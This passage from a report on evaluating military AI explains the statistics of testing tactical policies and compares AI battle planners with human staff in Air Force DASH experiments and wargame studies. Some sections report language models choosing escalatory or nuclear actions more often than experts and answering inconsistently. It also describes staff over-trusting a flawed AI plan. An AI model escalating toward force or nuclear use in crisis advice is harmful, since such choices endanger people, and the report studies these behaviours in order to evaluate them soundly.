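|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scenarios | 78 | – | 55 | 23 | 0 |
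| Fresh scenarios of familiar kinds | 74 | 4 | 55 | 19 | 0 |
| New terrain | 66 | 12 | 50 | 16 | 0 |
| New force mix | 70 | 8 | 52 | 18 | 0 |
| New enemy weapon | 49 | 29 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| New enemy tactic | 38 | 40 | 51 | −13 | 0 |
| New objective | 21 | 57 | 47 | −26 | 0 |
| Degraded sensors | 52 | 26 | 30 | 22 | 6 |

Across the six kinds of novelty, the policy succeeds 49 per cent of the time on average and the script 45 per cent. A developer could truthfully say that the policy outperforms the script in new situations, even though it does much worse when the enemy changes tactics or the objective changes.

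The 4-point gap on fresh scenarios suggests that the policy has not simply memorised its training. The gaps for the new weapon and degraded sensors are nearly equal, but comparing them with the script's losses helps to distinguish their causes. With degraded sensors, the script's success also falls, by 25 points, so most of the policy's loss probably comes from harder battles. With the new weapon, the policy loses 29 points and the script only 14, which suggests a weakness in the policy. The comparison is rough because the script's rules may suit some changes better than others.

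The new tactic hardly affects the script, but the policy drops 40 points. The policy probably learned to beat an enemy that stays in place, so training against more varied opponents might help. For the new objective, the developers should first check whether the policy receives the objective as an input. If it does not, more training with the same inputs will achieve little.

Under the claim as written, the policy passes on new terrain and new force mixes. It fails on the new weapon because its lead is below 10 points, and on the new tactic and objective because it misses both the required success rate and the required lead. With degraded sensors it meets both standards but still fails, because it fires on friendly units in six battles, which the claim forbids. The developers could narrow the claim to new terrain and new force mixes, but they would have to test the narrower claim on fresh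 scenarios because they would have chosen it after seeing these results.

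## How many trials a claim needs and what the numbers cover

In those invented results, the attack policy never fired on a friendly unit in its 500 battles on new terrain. The claim requires that this never happen, which no number of battles can prove. Trials without a failure can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit holds only for battles like the ones tested.

### A test without failures

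Let $p$ be the unknown probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that $n$ of them are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 500 battles without friendly fire, the limit is 0.6 per cent, so the policy might still fire on friendly troops as often as about once in every 170 battles.

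| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A policy that fails in 5 per cent of trials has slightly less than a one in twenty chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. This is what 95 per cent confidence means here. It is not the probability that the tested policy's failure rate is below 5 per cent, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

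*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same limit for small medical trials. In one example, a cancer drug causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31 per cent of patients. If seven patients take an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31 per cent, but little more. The same limit applies to small flight tests, such as those in which Lockheed Martin's sensor-equipped X-62A made 27 successful intercepts. Even if it had no failed attempts, the result would only support a failure rate below about 10 per cent.

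A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so showing a rate below 1 per cent would take about 470 trials. Testers have to set the number of trials in advance. If they instead continue until they have 59 trials in a row without a failure, even a policy that fails 5 per cent of the time will produce such a run, after fewer than 400 trials on average. If the developers repair the policy after a failure, the repaired version counts as a new policy and the count starts again from zero.

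The limit also applies only to the full mix of conditions tested. Drug-safety specialists calculate it separately for subgroups such as age bands, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 12 of 300 battles without a failure took place at night, the limit for night battles is 22 per cent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that reviewers of medical trials also ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. Similarly, a simulated battle that stops after 20 minutes cannot reveal a failure that would have occurred at 40 minutes.

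Success rates also need a margin of error. For a rate $p$ over $n$ independent trials, it is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This gives a margin of 4.4 points for the attack policy's 49 per cent against the new weapon, and the margin for its 8-point lead over the script is about 6 points. The true lead might well reach the required 10 points, and 500 battles for each system were too few to tell. Halving the difference between two systems roughly quadruples the number of battles needed to detect it. If a policy truly wins 55 per cent and the script 45, testers need about 300 battles for each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the policy is better at all. If the true lead is 5 points, they need about 1,200 for each. Running both systems in the same scenarios can reduce these numbers, because the difficulty of a scenario then affects both.

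### Many games on few scenarios

Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence about new scenarios, because the same ground and starting positions favour the same result each time. Black and Darken's 100,000 test games per seed used only ten starting scenarios. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation $\rho$, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. If each scenario has $m$ games, the *effective sample size* is

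$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is 100,000 and $m$ is 10,000. With $\rho = 0.1$ the divisor is about 1,001, so the games provide as much information about new scenarios as 100 games, each played in a different scenario. With $\rho = 1$ they provide as much as 10 such games.

For a policy that wins 60 per cent of its games overall, a correlation of 0.1 means that the win rate typically differs from scenario to scenario by about 15 points, which is not extreme. A correlation of 1 would mean that the policy always wins some scenarios and always loses the others.

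| Correlation | Effective sample | Margin on a 60% win rate | Upper limit on a failure never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | ±0.3 points | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 100 | ±9.6 points | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | ±30 points | 26% |

A developer who reports "60 per cent, plus or minus 0.3" may be right about the ten scenarios tested. With a correlation of 0.1, the plausible range for new scenarios is about 50 to 70 per cent. The bottom row is rough because the margin formula works poorly with so few independent results.

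Playing more games on the same scenarios can't make up for having few scenarios. With ten scenarios and a correlation of 0.1 between games on the same scenario, the effective sample can never exceed 10/0.1 = 100. A thousand games on a thousand different scenarios would give ten times as much information as 100,000 games on those ten, with a hundredth of the computing. If a test produced no failures, the correlation can't be estimated from the results because every game came out the same, so the cautious course is to use the number of scenarios as the sample size.

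The same applies to anything else that the trials share. A thousand different maps with one enemy script still contain only one enemy.

### The condition behind every limit

All these calculations assume that future situations come from the same source as the test situations. In the mailing-list discussion *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) states this condition for self-driving cars, whose test miles count if driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human miles they are compared with.

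The overall failure rate depends on how often each condition appears in the test, even when the test includes every condition. Suppose a policy fails in 0.5 per cent of day battles and 10 per cent of night battles. In a test with 90 per cent day battles, its overall failure rate is 1.45 per cent. In a campaign with equal numbers of day and night battles, the same policy fails 5.25 per cent of the time. Testers who recorded the two rates separately can recalculate the overall rate once they know the new mixture, but they cannot do this for terrain the test never included, such as a marsh.

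The Department of Defense wants the independent test set to reflect the operational space "with statistical significance", and leaves the details to each programme's requirements and test plans. The number of scenarios needed depends on which failure rate the test should rule out and for which mixture of conditions, so the plan has to state both.

### What theory offers when the situations change

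Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. They proved a limit on the error of a classifier that learns in one setting, the source $S$, and then works in another, the target $T$. In simplified notation,

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + \tfrac{1}{2}d + s + \lambda.$$

The first term, $\varepsilon_S$, is the error in the source setting, which testers can measure. The divergence $d$ ranges from 0 to 2 and reflects how well a program from a certain family can tell cases from the two settings apart. The allowance $s$ covers the error from estimating $d$ with a limited number of cases. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single rule can achieve across both settings.

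Suppose the source error is 5 per cent, and the best program for telling the two settings apart misclassifies 30 per cent of the cases from each. Half of $d$ is then 0.4, so the limit is 45 per cent before adding $s$ and $\lambda$. With 10,000 cases from each setting and a very simple family of classifiers (straight-line rules over nine measurements), $s$ adds 57 percentage points and the limit exceeds 100 per cent. With a million cases from each, $s$ would fall to about 7 points. The true error could be far lower than any of these limits, because a classifier may work well in marshland even when a program can easily tell marsh from woodland.

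The larger difficulty is that testers cannot measure all the terms in advance. Estimating $d$ requires a sample of cases from the target setting, and before a war nobody has recordings of a tactic the enemy has not yet used. Calculating $\lambda$ also requires the correct answers for those cases. The feigned retreats described earlier look like real ones on radar, so $d$ is zero, but the policy that always pursued was wrong 30 per cent of the time in training and 70 per cent once the enemy made the feint standard. Every other rule's error rates in the two settings also add up to 1, so $\lambda = 1$ and the theorem guarantees nothing.

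The theorem also covers single decisions, whereas a tactical policy's early actions change what it observes later. A second body of theory, called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), can deal with whole episodes. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply it to robots as follows:

1. Before looking at any environment, the designer spreads probability over a set of candidate policies. This is the prior, $P_0$.
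2. The designer runs the candidates in $N$ environments drawn independently from one source, and moves probability towards the policies that do well. The result is $P$.
3. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average cost of policies drawn from $P$ in new environments from that source is at most

$$\text{average training cost} + \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe run. $D(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far the designer's choice $P$ is from the prior $P_0$, so the formula penalises a choice that fits the training environments too closely. $N$ is the number of environments, so running the same ones repeatedly does not reduce the penalty.

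In one simulation, a wheeled robot had to avoid 20 to 40 cylinders. Majumdar and colleagues used 100 training environments and a tighter version of the formula to guarantee, with 99 per cent confidence, an average success rate of at least 82.2 per cent. The robot succeeded in about 91.3 per cent of 100,000 new environments. They also trained policies for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of at least 88.6 per cent. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, but this is a weak check because that result is compatible with any true rate from about 68 to 99 per cent. The drone also had no obstacle sensor, so motion-capture cameras tracked the obstacles and a computer turned their positions into simulated sensor readings.

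If testers can obtain 1,000 fresh environments, running one frozen policy in them gives a more precise answer than PAC-Bayes, with a margin of about 2 percentage points at a success rate of 91 per cent. PAC-Bayes is more useful when environments are scarce, because it also uses the training environments as evidence.

Majumdar and colleagues extended the guarantee to environments from a different source, but the designer has to assume a limit on how much the two sources differ. In their example, the new obstacles tended to be larger. With 5,000 training environments, they guaranteed 80.3 per cent success for any new source within the limit, and the robot achieved about 91.8 per cent on the one they tested. They measured the difference with the same function $D$, which becomes infinite if the new source can produce an environment that the old one could not. The guarantee therefore gives no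 useful lower bound on the success rate if the enemy brings a weapon that no training environment contained.

### An enemy who chooses the situation

An enemy's plan, unlike the weather, can depend on a policy's weaknesses. The situations that the policy meets then depend on the policy itself, which breaks the sampling assumption.

Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of attack. The policy defeats 99 of them every time and always loses to the other. A large random test will measure a success rate of about 99 per cent, and a test with 59 random trials has a 55 per cent chance of missing the fatal attack. Once the enemy finds that attack and uses only that one, the policy's success rate falls to zero. The enemy does not need a copy of the software to do this. Trying different attacks and repeating whichever works may be enough.

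Random trials estimate the average return over a fixed mixture of contexts, whereas a capable enemy looks for the context in which the return is lowest. The $3/n$ rule gives no limit for that worst case. Random trials are still the right way to measure the effect of conditions that nobody chooses, such as fog or an engine fault. Testers also need opponents who adapt to the policy to measure the effect of the enemy's choices.

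### The miles needed to test self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have no such enemy, but showing that they are safe would still take a very large number of test miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. The times in the table are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

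| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

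Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. The zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. The cars may have been much safer than human drivers, but 1.3 million miles was too short a distance to establish that.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the need for billions of miles. Young uses epidemiological methods and a different criterion, based on the "Vision Zero" goal for fatal crashes, and calculates that millions of miles are enough in the United States and China. Sweden would still need 1.9 billion because fatal crashes are already so rare there. A required number of trials is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the criterion and baseline used to calculate it.

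Many combat claims are easier to test than road safety because failures are more common. If a policy wins half its fights, a few hundred varied battles can give a useful estimate of its win rate. Friendly fire, like road deaths, is rare, so testing for it takes far more trials. In 2003, Patriot's record was about one wrongful shootdown in 20,000 sorties. Showing that a replacement does better would take about 60,000 independent sorties without a wrongful shootdown, more than the coalition flew in that campaign.

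The baseline can also change during a long test. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start might be worse than them by the end. The conditions of a war can change much faster.

### Reducing the number of live trials

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other methods besides test-driving, including simulation, and that some uncertainty will remain even then. The Department of Defense recommends alternating between cheap and expensive tests. Testers first run large batches of simulations to find where the system plainly fails or easily succeeds, then use the expensive, accurate tests for conditions where the result would be most informative. If the two kinds of test disagree, the simulator usually contains a wrong assumption, which the testers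 should fix before running the batch again. The department acknowledges that methods able to cover many circumstances rely on simplifications that make them less accurate.

Live trials limit what anyone can claim about the real system, even after many simulated ones. Suppose a policy completes a million random simulated fights without breaking a safety limit, and 30 random live flights all end as the simulator predicted. The failure rate in simulation is below 3 in a million, but real flights could still depart from the simulation up to 9.5 per cent of the time, and any of those departures might be a failure. If the testers instead choose the 30 flights they expect to be most informative, they learn more about the simulator's faults but can't use this calculation.

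Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes many runs, even in simulation. Estimating a probability $p$ to within a relative error $r$ takes about $1/(pr^2)$ random runs. For a relative error of 1 per cent, *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that an event that happens once in a thousand runs requires 10 million runs. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives a figure of 10 billion for an event that happens once in a million.

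*Importance sampling* reduces the number of trials needed by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and giving each one less weight. If a situation $x$ has real probability $p(x)$ and the tester generates it with probability $q(x)$, its weight is $p(x)/q(x)$. Suppose enemy decoys appear in one fight in 1,000, and a policy fails in 20 per cent of those fights and in no others. Its true failure rate is 0.02 per cent. In 10,000 random fights, a tester would see about two failures, too few for a useful estimate. If half the fights include decoys, the tester sees about 1,000 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 1,000 × 0.002/10,000, which is again 0.02 per cent, and the typical error falls from about 70 per cent of the true value to about 3 per cent.

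*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) states that importance sampling is unbiased only if the tester's scheme can generate every failure that could really happen. A tester who concentrates on decoys and leaves out jamming will get a precise estimate that is too low. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes sampling schemes built around the most likely case in each separate cluster of dangerous situations, but someone has to find the clusters first. Long episodes can also make the estimate unreliable, because the weights multiply at every step. If the tester's scheme changes the probability of each step by a factor of only 1.1, a fight with 100 steps can end with a weight of nearly 14,000, and a few such fights may dominate the estimate.

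For military use, the weakest number in the decoy example is the frequency of decoys, one fight in 1,000, because it is a guess about the enemy's habits. If decoys appear in one fight in 50, the failure rate is 0.4 per cent, twenty times the estimate, and more simulation will not correct the guess. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied the method to cars changing lanes and could base its model of other drivers on ordinary traffic, but there is no comparable record of how a future enemy will behave.

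A deliberate search for failures requires no assumption about how often each situation will occur, but it cannot estimate a failure rate. A program or a person changes the scenario step by step to make the policy do worse, and may find in a few hundred runs a failure that random sampling would miss in a million. Finding forty failures this way doesn't show how often the policy fails, because the scenarios were chosen to make it fail. Finding none doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate either, because the search may have missed the scenarios where the policy fails. But testers can replay each failure they find, and one is enough to refute a claim such as "never fires on a friendly unit".

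## Comparing AI planners with human staff on unfamiliar problems

A simulated battle ends in success or failure, but a plan produced by a software tool is usually never carried out, so experts have to judge whether it would work. A score of 70 per cent means little until trained people have tried the same problems. The US Air Force has made such comparisons since April 2025 in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event, software companies develop tools for a narrow part of the planning process, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, provide the human comparison.

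### DASH-1 and DASH-2

DASH-1 tested tools for deciding which actions towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and an Air Force team wrote the tools. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided, then similar scenarios with the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. The tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". The aided runs came second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

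DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system for a given target. Six companies and an Air Force team took part. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the tools were about 400 times faster per plan. But Claude added that the tools' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

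The official account sounds more favourable. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour.

Suppose 70 per cent of plans are valid, whether a human staff or an AI tool writes them. A staff that writes three plans has about one bad plan to find, while a tool that generates 300 for the same problem leaves about 90. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports a general's example of an error, in which an infrared-guided weapon was chosen for a target in cloudy weather. Finding that mistake requires someone who knows both the weapon and the forecast, and checking hundreds of plans this way could use up the time the tool saved.

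One company's recommendations were about 70 per cent valid, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, said a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. His estimate applies to problems the developers had already seen. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the developers also sat beside the battle managers and improved their tools between 45-minute simulations. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it makes the final score closer to a validation score than to an independent test result.

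### DASH-3

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, the tools had to generate fuller courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. Six companies and one military team supplied the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Some problems were ordinary Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft after damage to their base. Others were well outside the operators' normal training, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

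People typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of these viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools took less than a minute and that the best of them reached 97 per cent. The organisers said they saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output).

Luck is unlikely to explain the 49-point gap between the best AI tool, at 97 per cent, and typical human performance, at 48 per cent. If there were 20 problems with one plan each, and all six companies' tools were really no better than the people, the best of the six would score about 62 per cent on average. But the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the best human crew's, so we can't compare typical tools with typical people, or the best tool with the best crew.

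The human figure is also the share of plans that were valid, rather than the share of problems for which a crew found a valid plan. If a crew writes three plans, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being valid, it has at least one valid plan 86 per cent of the time, since $1 - 0.52^3 \approx 0.86$. The true figure would probably be lower, because a crew that misunderstands the problem may get all three plans wrong. The crew would also have to choose a valid plan from the three.

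Ohlund explained other limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their probabilities of success. People under time pressure forgot or misremembered some of this, while the best tools retained all of it, an advantage that would also matter in war. But the company with the 97 per cent score had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text into a form its software could use. The score therefore reflects both the tool and its developers' preparation, which someone would have to repeat for new documents. A cleaner briefing might also have helped the human crews.

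The operators were at a disadvantage. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, although SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports a mix of junior and senior people. The operators normally use classified networks and real performance data, but the experiment used unclassified approximations so that the companies could take part. The organisers also deliberately put them under stress. A staff with naval, space and electronic-warfare specialists might have done much better than 48 per cent. The tools had no background in joint operations either, so the comparison was not entirely one-sided.

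Weather was only a small part of the test. The simulation could not fully include it, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error the general described after DASH-2. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

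Even with these limits, DASH-3 is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can combine unfamiliar written facts into workable plans faster and more reliably than a mixed group of operators under pressure. The Air Force could show how much unfamiliarity mattered by publishing separate scores for the ordinary and the unusual problems. If people scored 80 per cent on airstrikes and 20 per cent on the drifting ship, while the tool scored 97 per cent on both, the evidence that the tool generalises would be much stronger than if neither side's score differed between the two.

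### Facts in the briefing and facts nobody briefed

A fact that is new to a planner can still be easy to use if the briefing includes it. For example, if the 20-page briefing lists a jammer as defeating a certain enemy missile 80 per cent of the time, a tool that has never encountered either device can look up the number and plan around it. This kind of novelty mainly tests reading and combining information.

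Now suppose the enemy has modified the missile so that the jammer no longer works, and nobody on the friendly side knows. Evaluators who have the same 20 pages will mark a plan that relies on the jammer as valid. The first sign of trouble comes when missiles hit two aircraft that were using it. If the briefing is right, two hits in two attacks have a probability of $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Say the staff had put the chance of such a modification at 10 per cent, and the modified missile always hits. The chance that the briefing is wrong is now

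$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.04} \approx 74\%.$$

A good planner would stop relying on the jammer. The published DASH scores do not measure whether the tools would do so, because they rate plans rather than responses to evidence that contradicts the briefing.

Some anecdotal evidence on omitted facts comes from the US Army War College. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack in which Army strategists in training used Donovan, a planning assistant built on the language model GPT-4o. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan; the facilitator raised it, but Donovan did not. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason abductively, as Hunter and Bowen also argue. However, the students missed Taiwan too, and a single exercise with a 2024 model is poor evidence about what newer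 models would notice.

In another of their games, Donovan suggested a plan that did not account for limited resources. The team took about 30 minutes to find the flaw, and even then one member defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". A tool's score alone would not reveal this effect, so testers also have to measure how people perform when they use the tool.

Omissions can also come from the people who set up a tool. At the Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students analysed a mission by the usual method in about five hours, while two students using a set of AI agents took two hours. The AI version lacked a risk assessment, and Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) attributes the omission to gaps in the agents' instructions. An experienced human staff would probably have included one without being told to, because doctrine calls for it and they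 are used to doing it.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three earlier tasks in an experiment called MASH. One tool identified possible actions, a second matched weapons and other systems to them, and a third built courses of action. Different companies made the three tools in each simulation. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* reports a battle manager's statement that one assignment had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tools they could complete five or six in that time. By then the operators had a week's practice, and the developers had been revising the tools.

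Combining tools can also compound their errors. A chain of three tools, each right 90 per cent of the time, is right only 73 per cent of the time if their errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Thirteen steps at 97 per cent each would give 67 per cent. Human checks between steps could raise these figures but would slow the process. Ohlund said that analysis of the MASH data was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

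A further DASH round in July 2026 compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during a run. This is a harder test than a fixed briefing, but if the organisers announce the changes, they are still part of the briefing. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) gives no accuracy figures. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". A single percentage of valid plans would be a poor measure for such problems.

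### Experts and language models in the same wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) is one of the most direct comparisons between experts and language models. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, and each simulated a whole team's discussion.

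The researchers counted how often each side chose each of 21 possible actions. They also checked whether teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by experts | Aggressive in move two after aggressive move one | Aggressive in move two after de-escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
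| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

"About as often" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is weaker than showing that the frequencies are equal. The more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions, but Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best choice, so fewer matches do not mean worse decisions. Matching experts measures similarity, and a planner that found a better answer than the experts would score lower.

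The simulated teams also varied less than real ones would. The researchers described all members of some teams as strict pacifists and all members of others as aggressive sociopaths, but found no significant difference in the teams' choices. The simulated members rarely disagreed, even when instructed to reach agreement through discussion. Using these models to stand in for a range of human staffs would have given much less variety than the descriptions suggested.

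All three models are now old. Two 2026 studies used newer ones but had no human players. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had frontier models lead opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 scenarios written by experts. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a human baseline and recommend collecting one. Their results show how the newer models behave, but not whether experts would behave differently.

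### Wording, missing information and repeated questions

A planner's answer should not change when only the wording of a problem changes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* tested this by adding sentences to a crisis description, stating that the country's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The added sentences also contain some information, so part of the effect may be reasonable.

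The country receiving the advice made more difference. Across all models, the share was 31 per cent when the adviser served North Korea and 10 per cent when it served the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling this bias, because countries' nuclear doctrines differ.

They also asked every question five times, with the answer options in a new random order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the escalation questions, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. An earlier study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), also found that decisions changed when researchers reworded a prompt or ran it again.

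The 43 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because a model that gave its preferred answer 85 per cent of the time would give it five times in a row only 44 per cent of the time ($0.85^5 \approx 0.44$). The researchers also used a setting that allows random variation between answers. Nobody in these studies asked an officer the same question five times, so there is no human figure to compare with. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions but chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

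Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by leaving out the president's three priorities: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation, in that order. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to hold fire. Including them had no significant effect in the second move. A human staff might also plan differently without the priorities, but it could ask for them, whereas players in this game could only choose from a list of actions.

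Tests with a fixed list of options can miss sensible answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation and 39 per cent of the others. All 14 "none of the above" answers about arms control proposed conditional cooperation.

Neither wargame comparison tested how planners handle conflicting reports, such as a drone and a patrol placing the same missile launcher in different valleys. This is a serious gap because conflicting reports are a common source of ambiguity, and a planner has to decide whether to trust one, check both or make a plan that works either way.

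### Designing a fair human baseline

For a fair comparison, testers should use one set of problems to choose the best tool, then freeze it and score it on another set. They should recruit staff with the expertise the problems require, including people from other services where necessary, and report results separately for each experience level. Comparing a tool with junior operators is useful if the tool will assist them, but the comparison doesn't support a claim that the tool outperforms trained planners.

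The AI planner and the human staff need the same information in a usable form. If developers spend two days cleaning the data, testers should record that time and give the staff the cleaned version too. Another run with the raw documents would show how much the planner depends on this preparation.

The comparison should include people alone, the tool alone and people using the tool. The third arrangement is closest to the intended use, and the Donovan game suggests that it can fail in ways the other two do not. Half the crews should start with the tool and half without it, then switch conditions and work on different problems, so that practice does not favour either condition.

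Each side should name one preferred plan by a common deadline, even if it submits others, so that a tool doesn't gain credit for one good plan among 300. Evaluators should receive all the plans in the same format, without knowing who or what wrote them. They should check legal limits and rules of engagement as well as military success, because, as *WARBENCH* (2026) points out, evaluations of AI planners rely mostly on tactical measures. Scoring should not treat the human version as perfect. The staff college experiment did this by rating the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, although the same article found the AI's problem and mission statements clearer. For ambiguous problems, an independent panel of officers can decide beforehand which actions are acceptable.

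The problems should vary what the planner knows.

| Information | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | All 20 pages are accurate | Make the best plan from them |
| Missing | The tankers' fuel levels are absent | Ask, or allow for low fuel |
| Conflicting | Two reports place a launcher in different valleys | Check, or plan for both |
| Wrong | The jammer no longer works | Change the plan after the first losses |

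Testers can also reword some problems without changing the facts, and run the tool several times on each. Several human staffs should attempt each problem too, because testers can't tell from one staff's answer how much competent staffs differ.

Testers should report the four rows of the table separately, because a tool that does much better than the staff when briefings are correct could outperform them on average and still do worse when a briefing is wrong.

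The test is manageable with 24 crews, half as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited. Each crew could attempt four problems alone and four with the tool. If two crews attempt each problem in each condition, the test covers 48 problems. At DASH-3's 19 minutes per problem, each crew would need about two and a half hours, plus time for briefing. Each row of the table would have only 12 problems, enough to detect a gap as large as the one in DASH-3 but not a difference of 15 points. Generating thousands of extra plans for the same 12 problems would not make the smaller difference detectable.

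## Red-team trials against an opponent who adapts

A *red-team trial*, in which people or programs try to make a system fail, tests how a policy copes with an enemy who reacts to what the policy does. A fixed briefing doesn't test this, because the planning problem stays the same whatever the planner answers.

### How a strong policy can have a reliable way to lose

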